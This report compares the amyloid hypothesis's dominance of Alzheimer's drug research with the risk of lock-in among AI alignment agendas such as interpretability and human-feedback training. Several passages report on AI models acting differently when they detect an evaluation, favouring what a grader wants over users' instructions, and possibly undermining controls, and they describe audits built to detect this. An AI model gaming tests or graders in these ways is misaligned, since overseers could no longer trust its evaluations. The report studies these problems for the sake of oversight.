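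Critics and defenders of the amyloid hypothesis agree that the field learned less from its favourite mouse experiment than it believed at the time. *Your Review* (2025), an essay by a molecular neuroscientist, re-examines the 1995 paper that introduced Athena's mouse. A commentary that *Nature* commissioned to accompany the paper suggested that the mouse had settled the argument over amyloid, perhaps for good. But the mouse made at least ten times as much of the human precursor protein as the brain of a person with Alzheimer's does. Schneider-Joseph, a convinced defender of the hypothesis, accepts that such extreme levels harmed mice directly, without tau, and that most findings from those mice did not carry over to people.

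None of this shows how much money amyloid should have received, because a hypothesis can be true and still have too many people working on it. Schneider-Joseph points out that in 2020 amyloid was the target of only 35% of phase 3 trials and 20% of phase 2 trials of drugs meant to change the course of the disease. Those shares don't seem excessive for the target with the best genetic evidence. It is much harder to defend targeting amyloid in 11 of the 12 largest terminated trials, since a fifth drug with the same target usually teaches the field less than a first drug with a new one. The premise looks right for the most expensive trials. It may also be right for laboratory research in the 1990s and 2000s, but nobody seems to have a good count of that spending.

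### A bet with a deadline

Herrup complained that researchers in the field could not name an experimental result that would make them give up the hypothesis. Schneider-Joseph has named one, although he works in AI safety and can't speak for Alzheimer's researchers. In 2025 he offered to bet that within 12 years a treatment aimed only at amyloid would slow cognitive decline by at least 75% in a randomised, placebo-controlled trial, with a p-value below 0.001. In lecanemab's trial, a 75% slowing would have reduced patients' decline by about 1.25 points on the 18-point scale, nearly three times the actual reduction.

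He also said he would concede early if a safe drug cleared amyloid very well in people without symptoms and still made no substantial progress towards 75%. He expected one suitable trial to report in 2027. Eli Lilly's TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3, which tests donanemab before symptoms appear, was still under way in September 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026).

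The bet is more precise than most defences of amyloid, but some results would not settle it. A 40% slowing, for example, would be the best result any amyloid antibody has had in a large trial but only about halfway to the target, so both sides could claim it as support. Schneider-Joseph also expects the best results from a drug that crosses more easily from the blood into the brain, which would give him a plausible excuse if an ordinary antibody did worse than he predicted.

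Even clear success for an anti-amyloid drug would be little evidence for or against the first premise. It would show that the target was right, but companies might still have reached the same drug sooner if they had made fewer copies of the early drugs.

### Institutions or evidence?

Guth blames institutions. He found that the 12 largest trials all began after a peer-reviewed journal had published another explanation of the disease, such as inflammation or the bacteria that cause gum disease, and that no company had used the alternative in designing its trial. He thinks regulators' precedents, amyloid researchers on review panels and fear of shareholders kept funding focused on amyloid.

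This is a weak test, because a rival explanation of Alzheimer's has nearly always been published somewhere. One of Guth's examples is a laboratory study that found amyloid can act against microbes, published nine months before a solanezumab extension began. A company would have been rash to redesign a large trial around that study.

Guth's account of the drugs that block the enzyme BACE also conflicts with his own dates. He writes that the third such drug entered phase 3 after the first two had failed, and the fourth after the third. But he dates the start of the large lanabecestat and elenbecestat trials to between September 2014 and October 2016, and Merck did not stop its first verubecestat trial until 2017. The later companies started their trials before Merck's failed, so they weren't ignoring its failure. Like Kitcher's high-minded chemists, they all pursued the same target at the same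 time.

He makes a similar mistake about aducanumab. He treats the extension that began in March 2020 as pure inertia, because Biogen had announced a year earlier that the drug would probably fail. But by the time the extension began, Biogen had also announced fuller data in which one of the two trials succeeded. Many experts doubted that analysis, but it gave the company a reason to continue.

More seriously, Guth had to infer motives from public trial records. He proposes a way to decide between his view and that of Dennis Selkoe, who thinks researchers converged on amyloid because the evidence was strong. If Selkoe were right, Guth argues, companies should have moved away from amyloid as failures accumulated, and they didn't. But an executive who sincerely thought the early drugs were poor tests of the hypothesis would also have carried on, and several of those drugs were poor tests.

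Better evidence for the second premise comes from people who saw the grant reviews, such as Itzhaki and Neve, and from Selkoe's admission that broader research would have left the field further ahead. Genetic evidence probably gave amyloid its early lead, and then grant panels and careers made that lead larger and harder to reverse, much as in Arthur's model.

### The "cabal" dispute

John Hardy and Bart De Strooper reject the harsher version of this story in their comments on *The Bad Medicine of Doctored* (2025), a page on Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's researchers. They were replying to *Doctored*, Charles Piller's 2025 book about fraud in Alzheimer's research and the dominance of amyloid.

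Hardy, whom the book names as a member of the "cabal", writes that genetics attracted him because it requires no assumptions about the cause of a disease. He and his colleagues endorsed the amyloid hypothesis only after finding mutations that pointed to it. De Strooper, who works in London and Leuven, denies belonging to any amyloid community, and some of his writing supports this. In 2012 he published a critical review of the idea that small clumps of amyloid are the toxic form, and in 2016 he wrote that a simple chain from amyloid to dementia was incompatible with what doctors see in patients.

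A strict cabal would hardly have let De Strooper, an alleged member, publish such things. But he was already eminent, so what he could publish tells us little about what happened to a junior applicant with a theory about herpes. Neither he nor Hardy discusses rejected grants. They answer the charge of conspiracy well, but the second premise requires only that reviewers honestly preferred the ideas they already knew.

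Amyloid researchers themselves also had trouble getting their side of the dispute published. Hardy says *Nature* commissioned a review of the book from him and then declined it because readers might see it as "blowback". Twenty-five scientists sent a letter to *The New York Times*, which had published an article by Piller, and never heard back. One of them was Malú Tansey, whose early talk on inflammation had been dismissed by a senior colleague. Her signature suggests that someone can suffer from the field's narrowness and still reject the accusation that the field is corrupt.

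### What the Lesné affair explains

The scandal that made many outsiders doubt amyloid research began with a 2006 paper in *Nature*. Sylvain Lesné, a scientist at the University of Minnesota, and his colleagues reported that a clump of amyloid called Aβ*56 caused memory loss in rats. In 2022 Piller published evidence that someone had manipulated images in the paper. *Nature* has since published a retraction, and Lesné has resigned from the university. Chivers writes in *A review of Charles Piller’s Doctored* that the paper has been cited about 2,300 times, although other researchers tried and failed to find the substance. He thinks the paper helped mislead the field.

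The strongest version of that claim is false, because a 2006 paper can't have caused a concentration that already existed. Hardy and Higgins had named the hypothesis in 1992, the Athena mouse dated from 1995, and the first amyloid antibody had entered human trials in 2005. Selkoe and Cummings replied to Piller in *Letter from Leading Alz Researchers* that the affair did not threaten the amyloid hypothesis. Schneider-Joseph checked the hundreds of papers in his notes and found very few that the affair affected.

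Hardy goes further, saying the paper had no great influence and that neither his review of the hypothesis nor the other major reviews cited it. Such limited influence is hard to reconcile with the paper's 2,300 citations, even allowing for those made in passing or in criticism. The affair probably encouraged interest in small clumps of amyloid, at a time when drugs aimed at other forms were starting to fail. Hardy accepts that several laboratories lost time and that attempts to repeat the work wasted several million dollars.

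In his defence, he also recalls that scientists doubted the paper in hallway conversations soon after it appeared, and that unreliable papers used to "quietly die" in this way. Chivers notes that many of the failed attempts to find Aβ*56 never reached a journal. Insiders could therefore hear about the doubts in conversation, while a student in another city would see only a famous paper. The affair is good evidence that the field was slow to correct itself in public, but poor evidence about why it chose amyloid.

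More retractions have followed. Ars Technica's *What’s the deal with Alzheimer’s disease and amyloid?* (2026) reports that in March the journal *Neurobiology of Aging* withdrew a 2011 paper that blamed a form of amyloid for memory loss. Misconduct also occurred in research on alternatives to amyloid. Another well-known scandal in Piller's book involves simufilam, a drug aimed at the protein filamin A, which Guth counts among those alternatives.

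Politicians have simplified the story still further. In May 2025 Kennedy, the US health secretary, told a Senate subcommittee that "the NIH went off the rails on Alzheimer's research 20 years ago". He said that a favourite researcher of an "old boys club" had proposed the amyloid hypothesis and that the NIH had then refused to fund any alternative. *Misinformation on Existing Alzheimer's Research Hinders Pathways to Cures* (UsAgainstAlzheimer's, 2025) quotes the speech and calls his comments false. Kennedy's date fits the Lesné paper much better than the hypothesis, so he seems to have merged the two. The Alzheimer's Association's figures on NIH projects also contradict his claim that other ideas got no funding.

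A doctor who treats Alzheimer's patients wrote on Alzforum that colleagues had told him of volunteers leaving amyloid trials, and that researchers were scrambling to save their grants. People had turned a fair complaint, that funders should have supported more ideas, into a reason to distrust the whole field. Those who would prefer to spend less on AI safety could use criticism of interpretability in the same way.

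### Would the other ideas have done better?

Funders eventually paid for large trials of other ideas, and those mostly failed too. Johnson & Johnson, for example, stopped a trial of posdinemab, an antibody against tau, in November 2025. AL002 was particularly discouraging because it activated its target, TREM2, but did not change amyloid, tau or signs of dying neurons. TREM2 is a receptor on the brain's immune cells with a strong genetic link to the disease, and is one of the alternatives that Guth criticises companies for neglecting.

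Someone who believes the alternatives were underfunded can reply that amyloid got many more chances than they did. At least four amyloid antibodies failed in phase 3 before or around the time lecanemab succeeded. If the field had judged the amyloid hypothesis by its first drug, it would have abandoned the hypothesis.

A small calculation shows how little one failure proves. Suppose a target has a 50% chance of being right, a drug aimed at a right target works 10% of the time, and a drug aimed at a wrong one never works. After one failed drug, the chance that the target is right is:

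(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.47

After ten independent failures, the probability is about 0.26. So if Alzheimer's drugs usually fail for reasons other than a wrong target, the failure of AL002 should hardly change anyone's opinion of TREM2. The same arithmetic makes failed amyloid drugs weaker evidence against amyloid, and anyone who applies it to one target has to apply it to the other.

Poor funding is a less convincing explanation for why semaglutide failed both of its large Alzheimer's trials. Novo Nordisk had already developed the drug for diabetes, so years of poor funding for Alzheimer's research had not held it back.

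Guth suggests a different reason why so many unrelated drugs failed. Companies tested nearly all of them on people who already had symptoms, in trials that lasted 18 months to two years and used the same scales. In families with inherited Alzheimer's, amyloid in the spinal fluid begins to change about 25 years before symptoms, tau accumulates 10 to 15 years before, and part of the brain's memory system is shrinking five years before. If most treatments need to start earlier, then more funding for research on inflammation or infection in 2000 might only have produced more failed trials. On this view, the field was locked into its way of testing drugs as much as its choice of target.

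Tau, which companies tested far less often than amyloid, is the best candidate for a neglected idea that would have succeeded. Biogen's tau drug diranersen has given encouraging results in phase 2. Volpe reports that after 96 weeks people on the lowest dose had declined 54% less on one test of thinking than people who started on placebo. Bell (2026), in *Biogen data highlight promise, questions surrounding tau-targeting Alzheimer’s drugs*, notes that nobody knows why higher doses did no better.

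Even if phase 3 confirms diranersen's benefit, more funding alone could not have produced the drug in the 1990s. Diranersen is an antisense drug, which blocks a gene's instructions before the cell can make the protein. Nusinersen, the first such drug for a muscle-wasting disease of the spinal cord, won US approval only in December 2016. More money might have brought tau drugs forward by some years, but nobody can say how many.

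The third premise is therefore likely true in its modest form, that with broader funding scientists would know more about the alternatives by now, including which ones to drop. But there is little evidence for the stronger form, that patients would already have a better drug.

### How alike are the two fields?

Nobody has to believe all of the amyloid story to worry about alignment, since Arthur's and Kitcher's models would apply anyway. The comparison helps only if the two fields share the features that make a field slow to change. They share some of them:

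| Feature | Alzheimer's drugs | Alignment | Is lock-in more likely in alignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and cost of a test | 18 months or more, with thousands of patients | Often days to months, with a small team | Less likely |
| What a test measures | Decline in the patients who need help | Mostly the behaviour of today's models | More likely |
| Agreement on success | Standard scales, with disputes over how much change matters | No standard measure | More likely |
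| Live agendas | Many, but one dominated the largest trials | At least six | Less likely |
| Commercial interest | Strong for any drug likely to win approval | Strong for methods that improve products | Depends on the agenda |
| Time available | Decades | Possibly a few years | Unclear |

Alignment research's biggest advantage over Alzheimer's research is speed. DeepMind's team could test sparse autoencoders and change its priorities within months. A drug company testing whether clearing plaque helps patients has to wait to see how much they decline.

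But the slow drug trials measured the outcome that mattered, while fast alignment tests rarely do. Alignment researchers worry about future systems that are more capable than their supervisors and may be trying to deceive them. They can't test such a system before someone builds it, so they study weaker models, or models they have deliberately given a bad aim. Alignment research may resemble Alzheimer's research when it had only mice, with quick experiments but no reliable way to tell which results would carry over to people.

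Alignment researchers also agree less about what counts as success. Everyone agrees that a dementia drug should preserve memory and independence, even when they argue about whether half a point on a rating scale matters. Nobody has an equivalent scale for alignment, and even measuring what a model can do is getting difficult. When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how METR did the analysis. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's post before publication. If researchers can't agree that an agenda has failed, its supporters have no clear point at which to abandon it.

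### A patient that reacts to the scan

An AI model can change its behaviour when it detects a test, which is a problem that amyloid research never had. A plaque looks the same whether or not anyone is scanning it. Patients who guess that they are on the real drug may report feeling better, but their disease does not adapt to one trial in a way that would skew the results of the next.

AI training can produce roughly that effect. Developers keep the versions of a model that do well on their tests, so they may select for good behaviour or for the ability to recognise a test. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) cites Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, which found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave. Such awareness partly explained the apparent drop in misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

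This makes lock-in harder to detect. Amyloid's supporters eventually had to explain many failed trials, but an alignment method that taught models to recognise tests would produce many apparent successes, and its share of the field would grow for what looked like good reasons. This difference between the fields makes lock-in more dangerous, but it is also one of the best arguments for interpretability, the agenda people most often suspect of lock-in.

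### How many years does lock-in need?

Alzheimer's researchers had more than 30 years to get stuck and recover. People who expect very capable AI soon think alignment may have only a few. Careers and review panels could still form around one idea in that time, because in Arthur's model lock-in depends on how many people arrive, not on how much time passes. About half of the AI safety papers counted from 2021 to 2025 appeared in 2025. A field growing that fast could make a generation's worth of decisions in two or three years.

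If the field's deadline is five years away, starting an agenda that needs ten may be pointless, even if it is the best one in principle. Researchers with short timelines might therefore reasonably concentrate on methods they can use now. Their concentration would be a deliberate choice, like NASA's in 1962. It would become lock-in if they kept to those methods after the deadline passed or after the methods stopped working on newer models.

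### Is human feedback a better match than interpretability?

Interpretability is an awkward match for amyloid because AI companies can do without it. DeepMind, for example, reduced its work on sparse autoencoders without having to change a product. A commenter on *a rocket interpretability analogy*, an online post about why interpretability is popular, argued that being useless for making models more capable may even have counted against the agenda.

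Training from human feedback is much harder to give up. Alignment researchers helped develop the method as a way to teach goals that nobody could write down. It then turned out to make chatbots far more pleasant to use, and companies adopted it everywhere. A count of papers on this and closely related methods shows how quickly it spread:

| Year | Human-feedback papers | Interpretability papers |
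|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 69 |
| 2022 | 43 | 81 |
| 2023 | 275 | 125 |
| 2024 | 1,010 | 257 |
| 2025 | 1,777 | 657 |

Human-feedback papers increased 71-fold in four years, far faster than interpretability papers. The steepest rise followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

The method clearly meets one condition for lock-in, which is that it is hard to abandon. Companies have collected ratings, hired people to manage the work and designed their training around the method. A company that stopped using it on its own would probably have a worse chatbot than its rivals. Past commitment plausibly explains part of the method's share too, although the method's usefulness explains a good deal of it.

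It also depends on a surrogate. A high rating shows that an answer pleased whoever or whatever graded it, and the grader may miss a mistake or prefer a flattering falsehood. The gap could widen as models take on work that people can't check. In another joint study with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader seems to want over users' instructions, or even over the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. (Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for output that scores well, includes training from feedback.)

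The argument is weaker on whether feedback receives a larger share of research than the evidence justifies. Most of this research aims to improve products, and the evidence that feedback does so is very good. Amyloid drugs had no comparable success for 20 years. The companies also use evaluations and monitoring alongside feedback. The danger is that a method with a strong record on today's chatbots becomes the default for much more capable systems because everything is already set up for it, without anyone having shown that it works there. FORTRAN, a sound choice that later became hard to abandon, may be a closer precedent than amyloid.

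Interpretability resembles amyloid research in its appeal to researchers and its reliance on proxy measures, but its funders can leave fairly easily. Human feedback is much harder to abandon, though its record so far is also much better.

### Could audits fix one method in place?

The US drug regulator strengthened amyloid's position in 2021 when it accepted a reduction in plaque on brain scans as grounds for approving a drug. Official AI audits could similarly entrench one method if companies had to pass a specific test to release a model. Companies would train their models to pass the test, universities would teach it, and researchers with a rival method would have to persuade the auditors to accept it before anyone had a reason to use it.

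OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, shows what early audits look like. OpenAI has agreed to let staff from four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) work inside the company. The arrangements cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

The projects so far are short and varied. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models are undermining the controls on themselves or their successors. They will examine whether training encourages this behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether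 anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. With Goodfire taking part, the programme includes interpretability, but only as one approach among several.

Four organisations with different methods are unlikely to lock in a single method. The auditors have also criticised an existing standard. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model, which was common until recently, misses risks that arise earlier inside the company. Apollo Research markets itself as an embedded evaluator, so it benefits from this argument, but the argument is sound and the practice is already changing.

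Access is a more immediate concern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but points out that the programme gives outside evaluators less access than employees, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them the same. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from many safety researchers. If only a few organisations can study the strongest models, their methods will improve fastest and their staff will become the obvious people to write any official standard. That would be a form of gatekeeping even if they all acted well. Apollo Research did secure the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, so outsiders will at least be able to see some of what it could not examine.

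### What AI researchers might multiply

AI systems could also do more of the alignment research themselves, and they might expand whatever agendas already exist. AI agents are easiest to use on tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Interpretability has many of these, such as labelling features or lowering reconstruction error, but the search for new ways to think about AI systems' goals has very few.

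Suppose 80 researchers work on an agenda whose results can be scored quickly and 20 work on one whose results can't. If AI multiplies the first group's output by ten and the second group's by two, the first agenda has the equivalent of 800 researchers and the second has 40. The first agenda's share of the total output has risen from 80% to about 95%, even though no researcher has switched agendas.

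A rising share isn't necessarily bad for the field. In the earlier example with methods A and B, where returns fall quickly, a move from 80 and 20 people to the equivalent of 800 and 40 raises the chance that at least one method succeeds from 0.67 to 0.70. The smaller agenda still gains because its total effort has doubled. The field would be harmed if funders took the larger agenda's many results as a sign of promise and moved the remaining 20 people there.

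AI could also make it easier to leave a research agenda. A scientist who has spent ten years on one method might learn another in months with an AI assistant, and a small team with many agents might supply the critical mass that Kitcher's neglected method needed. Which effect is stronger will depend partly on who sets the agents' tasks. If companies assign whatever tasks already have a score, the agents will mostly produce more of the same research.

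## Warning signs and how often they mislead

If an agenda in alignment can become entrenched within two or three years, funders need to notice this happening while most of the field still thinks the work is going well. Six signs might help them, and an outsider could check most of these from published papers, trial registers and grant records. Nobody tracked these signs in Alzheimer's research at the time, so the dates here are rough estimates.

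| Sign | What an outsider could measure | First visible in Alzheimer's research | Interpretability today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters explain failures only afterwards | The share of explanations that someone wrote down before the result | 2012, when a subgroup seemed to rescue solanezumab | Mostly absent: DeepMind's team predicted that sparse autoencoders would win and reported that they lost |
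| Proxy measures improve but real outcomes do not | Both measures, plotted side by side over time | 2010 with semagacestat, and more clearly in 2017 with verubecestat | Present: more accurate reconstruction has not reliably meant truer explanations |
| Critics leave or relabel their work to fit | What a list of known critics is publishing five years later | About 2002, going by personal accounts | Unknown: nobody has followed the critics |
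| The same people set the agenda and judge it | Names that appear both on review panels and among the most-funded researchers | 2004, going by one applicant's written reviews | Present: a few AI companies choose much of the research, carry it out and assess it |
| Bad results leave confidence unchanged | Yearly forecasts from the same researchers | 2016, on weak evidence | Absent: several teams lowered their expectations soon after poor results |
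| No stated result would end the work | A written result with a number and a date | By 2010, when large trials were already failing and nobody had said how many failures were too many | Present: Leo Gao's programme has no date, and Anthropic's 2027 goal has no agreed measure |

### Why there is always an excuse

An explanation offered after a failure may still be correct. *Amyloid-β in Alzheimer's Disease* (Daly, Houot and colleagues, 2020) lists five conditions a drug trial must meet to really test the amyloid hypothesis: correct diagnosis, treatment at the right stage, the right form of amyloid as the target, the right way of attacking it and the right dose. If each condition independently has an 80% chance of holding, all five hold in only about 33% of trials (0.8⁵), and supporters could point to a real flaw in the other two-thirds.

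Guth thinks the pattern of failure was visible by 2014 and unmistakable by 2016. With these made-up numbers, the six drugs that had failed by 2014 would count as about two fair tests, so 2014 seems early to see a pattern.

An explanation for a failed trial generally deserves more weight if someone raised it before the failure. Chemists were already worried about semagacestat's effect on other proteins before the drug failed, so that explanation is more credible than one based on a subgroup that someone noticed afterwards. Herrup lists some explanations that would fit almost any failed trial, such as the need to start earlier, choose patients more carefully or design trials more efficiently.

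Drug companies had rules for ending individual trials. They stopped ten of Guth's 12 largest trials because the drug was not working, in some cases after an analysis they had planned in advance. But a rule for stopping one drug doesn't determine when to stop trying others of the same kind. Interpretability research has a similar gap. DeepMind's team gives an exploratory project about two weeks to show promise, but nobody has named a result that would lead AI companies to shrink their interpretability research as a whole.

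### How closed is the circle?

Comparing the names on review panels is one way to find out whether a field is judging itself. Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2023), in *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, developed a broader measure. They trained a model to give every biomedical paper a position in a "social space", where papers by people who work together lie close to each other. The distance between two papers is:

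distance = 1 − cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two positions. For each small area of research, they averaged the distance between its papers and the papers that had cited them in the past two years. A low average means most of the citations come from a close circle of collaborators.

Their main example is the attempt to repair hearts with stem cells. In 2002 Piero Anversa's group published evidence that the heart contains cells able to regrow damaged muscle. The paper gathered citations quickly, but mostly from nearby researchers. Anversa sat on NIH panels and journals' editorial boards, and reviewed hundreds of papers for one leading journal. Other laboratories could not repeat the early experiments, journals retracted more than 30 papers, and Anversa had to leave Harvard. An early paper on cancer immunotherapy gained attention more slowly, but from a much wider range of groups. That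 work led to a Nobel Prize in 2018.

Two hand-picked examples are weak evidence, so Kang and colleagues also followed 28,504 areas of biomedicine. They counted an area as collapsed if its citations dropped unusually sharply over two years and kept declining on average. Of these areas, 4,480 (15.7%) collapsed. The odds of collapse in a given year were 74% higher for areas with a narrow circle (one standard deviation below average) than for those with a wide one (one standard deviation above).

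Areas with a narrow circle do collapse more often, but narrowness is a poor warning sign because most such areas don't collapse. An average area had about a 0.34% chance of collapsing in any one year. Kang and colleagues' estimate implies roughly 0.45% for areas with a narrow circle and 0.26% for those with a wide one. Over 46 years, the average length of their records, about 19% of the narrow areas and 11% of the wide ones would collapse.

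Nobody seems to have calculated this measure for interpretability, although the citation data exist. A low score would be hard to interpret in such a young field. Kang and colleagues accept that a risky project may need a small, close group at the start.

### What 445 articles show about confidence

Simon Lovestone, a dementia researcher, told the *Financial Times* in 2017 that his field had "acted like a herd". To test this, Daly and colleagues sampled a random tenth of the roughly 5,400 articles that cited Hardy and Higgins's 1992 statement of the amyloid hypothesis. They excluded 95 unsuitable articles and classed the citations in the other 445 as neutral (62%), positive (35%) or negative (3%). They concluded that the field had not behaved like a herd.

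Guth takes the same percentages as evidence that researchers did not lose confidence as the trials failed, but they combine articles from 27 years and so can't show whether confidence changed. The sample has 123 articles from before 2010 and 322 from later. If 60% of the earlier articles and only 25% of the later ones had been positive, the combined figure would still be 35% despite the drop in confidence. Testing Guth's claim requires comparing citations from before and after the main failures.

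Daly and colleagues did find that, as the years passed, articles citing the hypothesis positively tended to mention it earlier in their reference lists. They take this to mean that the 1992 article was becoming an established authority for its supporters. The correlation was weak, at −0.19, and the position of a reference is a very indirect measure of belief.

Daly and colleagues' case that the field was not following a herd is not conclusive either. When they classified each article's overall conclusion instead of its citation, 65% favoured amyloid and 11% opposed it. Of the 110 articles that tested the hypothesis with original research, 98 supported it, which they regard as good evidence for the hypothesis. But the percentage would also be high if positive results were easier to publish, and the large trials were failing during many of the same years.

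Better evidence against herding is that articles with conclusions unfavourable to amyloid received an average of 13.6 citations a year, compared with 7.9 for favourable ones. Researchers were evidently reading the critics who got published. But the figures don't cover critics who could not get published, and the study also left out articles that nobody had cited. The journal, the *Journal of Alzheimer's Disease*, was probably not biased in favour of amyloid, since Guth says the amyloid critic George Perry set it up to publish other ideas.

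Behl offers a different kind of evidence that supporters' confidence had not changed. He compared the diagrams of the cascade that they published for the hypothesis's tenth and 25th anniversaries, and found that the later one added little. Semagacestat, bapineuzumab and solanezumab had all failed by the time it appeared in 2016. But those drugs had been poor tests of the hypothesis, and the supporters also listed open questions, including which forms of amyloid and tau are toxic.

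Asking the same researchers each year how likely they think an agenda is to succeed would be much more informative than either method. Interpretability researchers could start now, before the next major success or failure affects their memory of what they expected.

### Cholesterol before 1994

In 1992 a careful critic could have used many of these signs to argue against lowering cholesterol. *An interpretive history of the cholesterol controversy* (Steinberg, 2004) traces the idea that cholesterol causes heart disease to Nikolai Anitschkow, a Russian pathologist who fed cholesterol to rabbits in 1913. Their arteries developed damage much like that in human heart disease. Other scientists dismissed the finding because the rabbits' cholesterol was extraordinarily high and because rats and dogs on the same diet stayed healthy. Critics of the amyloid mice similarly objected to unnatural levels,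 and they were largely right, but Anitschkow had found a real cause of human disease.

By the early 1990s, cholesterol-lowering drugs were improving the proxy but not overall survival, the outcome that mattered most. *Should there be a moratorium on the use of cholesterol lowering drugs?* (Davey Smith and Pekkanen, 1992) combined trials in people who did not yet have heart disease. The drugs lowered the odds of dying from heart disease by 28%, but the odds of dying from any cause were 16% higher, an increase that could have been due to chance. In one large trial of clofibrate, deaths rose by 44% during treatment.

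Even statins, the drugs that later settled the argument, looked bad at first. In the first year of a lovastatin trial, 33 of 6,582 people on the drug died, compared with 3 of 1,663 on placebo.

Clofibrate's bad result hardly reduced confidence in cholesterol-lowering drugs. British doctors prescribed less of it, but many turned to a related drug, bezafibrate, whose long-term effects nobody had tested. Total prescriptions of cholesterol-lowering drugs in the UK trebled between 1986 and 1990. *Cholesterol lowering trials in coronary heart disease* (1992) found that other papers cited supportive trials almost six times as often as the rest. It concluded that lowering cholesterol was unlikely to prevent heart disease and that claims to the contrary relied on selective citation.

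Critics also accused the field of judging itself. In 1984, a large trial found that lowering cholesterol reduced heart disease. The NIH then asked an expert panel for advice, and the panel unanimously recommended treatment. The cardiologist Michael Oliver complained that the organisers had chosen members who would predictably recommend it. A journalist suggested that research money from Merck, which made a statin, had influenced five prominent supporters. Steinberg was one of the five, so his history is an insider's account.

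The Scandinavian simvastatin trial settled much of the argument in 1994. The American College of Cardiology's *Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study Group* (2010) describes a trial that followed 4,444 people with angina or a previous heart attack for a median of 5.4 years. The primary endpoint was death from any cause, the outcome that critics had said was not improving. *In the wake of the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study trial* reports that simvastatin reduced such deaths by 30%. Oliver eventually accepted the hypothesis and campaigned for vigorous treatment.

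Davey Smith and Pekkanen's advice was reasonable in hindsight. They had questioned treatment for people without heart disease, whom the Scandinavian trial did not include. They had also advised doctors to wait for the large statin trials already under way, and had not rejected the hypothesis. Anyone who took the warning signs in 1992 as proof that the hypothesis had failed would have been wrong within two years.

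### Neural networks before 2012

Neural networks now underlie every major chatbot, but in the 1990s and 2000s many machine-learning researchers preferred other methods. *Interesting Neural Network Papers at ICML 2011* (2011), a blog post about a leading machine-learning conference, recalls that "neural" had once been a disreputable word, so researchers had used "deep learning" instead. It notes that the conference had four sessions on neural networks and suggests they were making a comeback. In 2012 a neural network won ImageNet, a major image-recognition contest, by a wide margin, and much of the field soon adopted the method.

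Several of the signs would have raised a false alarm here too. Supporters blamed disappointing results on slow computers and too little training data, which sounded like an excuse but was largely correct. Much of the early evidence was also weak. In leading neural-network journals in 1993 and 1994, a third of the articles on learning algorithms did not test them on any realistic problem, and only 6% gave results for more than one real-world problem. A small group stayed confident anyway, and seems never to have said what result would make them stop.

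Supporters of neural networks relabelled their work to drop an unpopular name, whereas the critics described in the table would adopt a popular one to work in a locked-in field. A change of label therefore shows which ideas are in favour, but is not evidence of their merit.

Neural networks also lacked the large share of money and people that lock-in requires. If any researchers were locked in before 2012, they were probably the ones who avoided neural networks. Still, a funder who relied on these warning signs might have cut a small agenda that deserved more support.

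### Which signs separate the cases?

| Sign | Amyloid before 2022 | Cholesterol before 1994 | Neural networks before 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late explanations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proxies improve, outcomes do not | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Critics leave or relabel | Some did | The best-known critics stayed | Supporters relabelled instead |
| Self-judging | Yes, according to critics | Yes, according to critics | Not in the field as a whole |
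| Unchanged confidence | Probably | Yes | Yes, among a small group |
| No result that would end the work | Yes | Unclear | Apparently |

Explanations offered after the fact and unchanged confidence are the least useful signs, because both appeared in the two cases where persistence succeeded. People who believe in a difficult idea behave much the same way whether they are right or wrong. Accusations that researchers are judging their own work are not much more useful, since critics made them as forcefully about cholesterol as about amyloid.

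The gap between proxies and outcomes is a more useful warning sign if outsiders also look for partial success. Before 1994, cholesterol treatment was reducing deaths from heart disease, even though total deaths had not fallen. Before 2012, neural networks were reading handwritten cheques for banks. Amyloid drugs had no comparable success in patients until aducanumab's disputed trial in 2019. The amyloid hypothesis had made good predictions about genes, but those concerned the cause of the disease, not its treatment.

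It also matters whether people outside the agenda can confirm the success. Anyone could count the deaths in the Scandinavian trial, and the ImageNet organisers scored every method on the same pictures. Outsiders tried to repeat the early heart stem-cell experiments and failed.

Interpretability does moderately well by this standard. It has helped find faulty training data and expose a model that behaved better when it detected a test. These partial successes on tasks that matter put interpretability ahead of where amyloid drugs were before 2019. But most of the evidence comes from companies testing their own models, and simpler methods have often done as well. It would be much more convincing if independent teams repeated the audits on models with unknown flaws than if reconstruction improved again.

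### Why amyloid cannot show how often large bets fail

People now tell the amyloid story with hindsight, but an executive in 2012 knew only that several drugs had failed and that most had been poor tests of the hypothesis. A cardiologist in 1992 was in a similar position with cholesterol drugs. Both could say that earlier treatments had been too weak, and both were at least partly right. The better cholesterol drug cut deaths by 30%, while the better amyloid drugs slowed decline by about half a point on an 18-point scale. Nobody could have predicted that difference from how the two fields behaved beforehand.

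Critics cite amyloid because it disappointed, so it can't show what share of large bets disappoint. This report likewise includes cholesterol and neural networks because they succeeded. They show that the warning signs can mislead, but not how often.

Estimating the failure rate would require a list of large research bets drawn up before anyone knew the results. Kang and colleagues come closest, because they followed thousands of research areas whether or not the areas collapsed. But their 15.7% collapse rate depends on how sharp a fall in citations counts as a collapse, and it drops to 8% or 3% with stricter cutoffs. They also built their areas around papers by star scientists. A fall in citations doesn't make an idea wrong, since researchers may stop citing a correct idea once it has become common knowledge.

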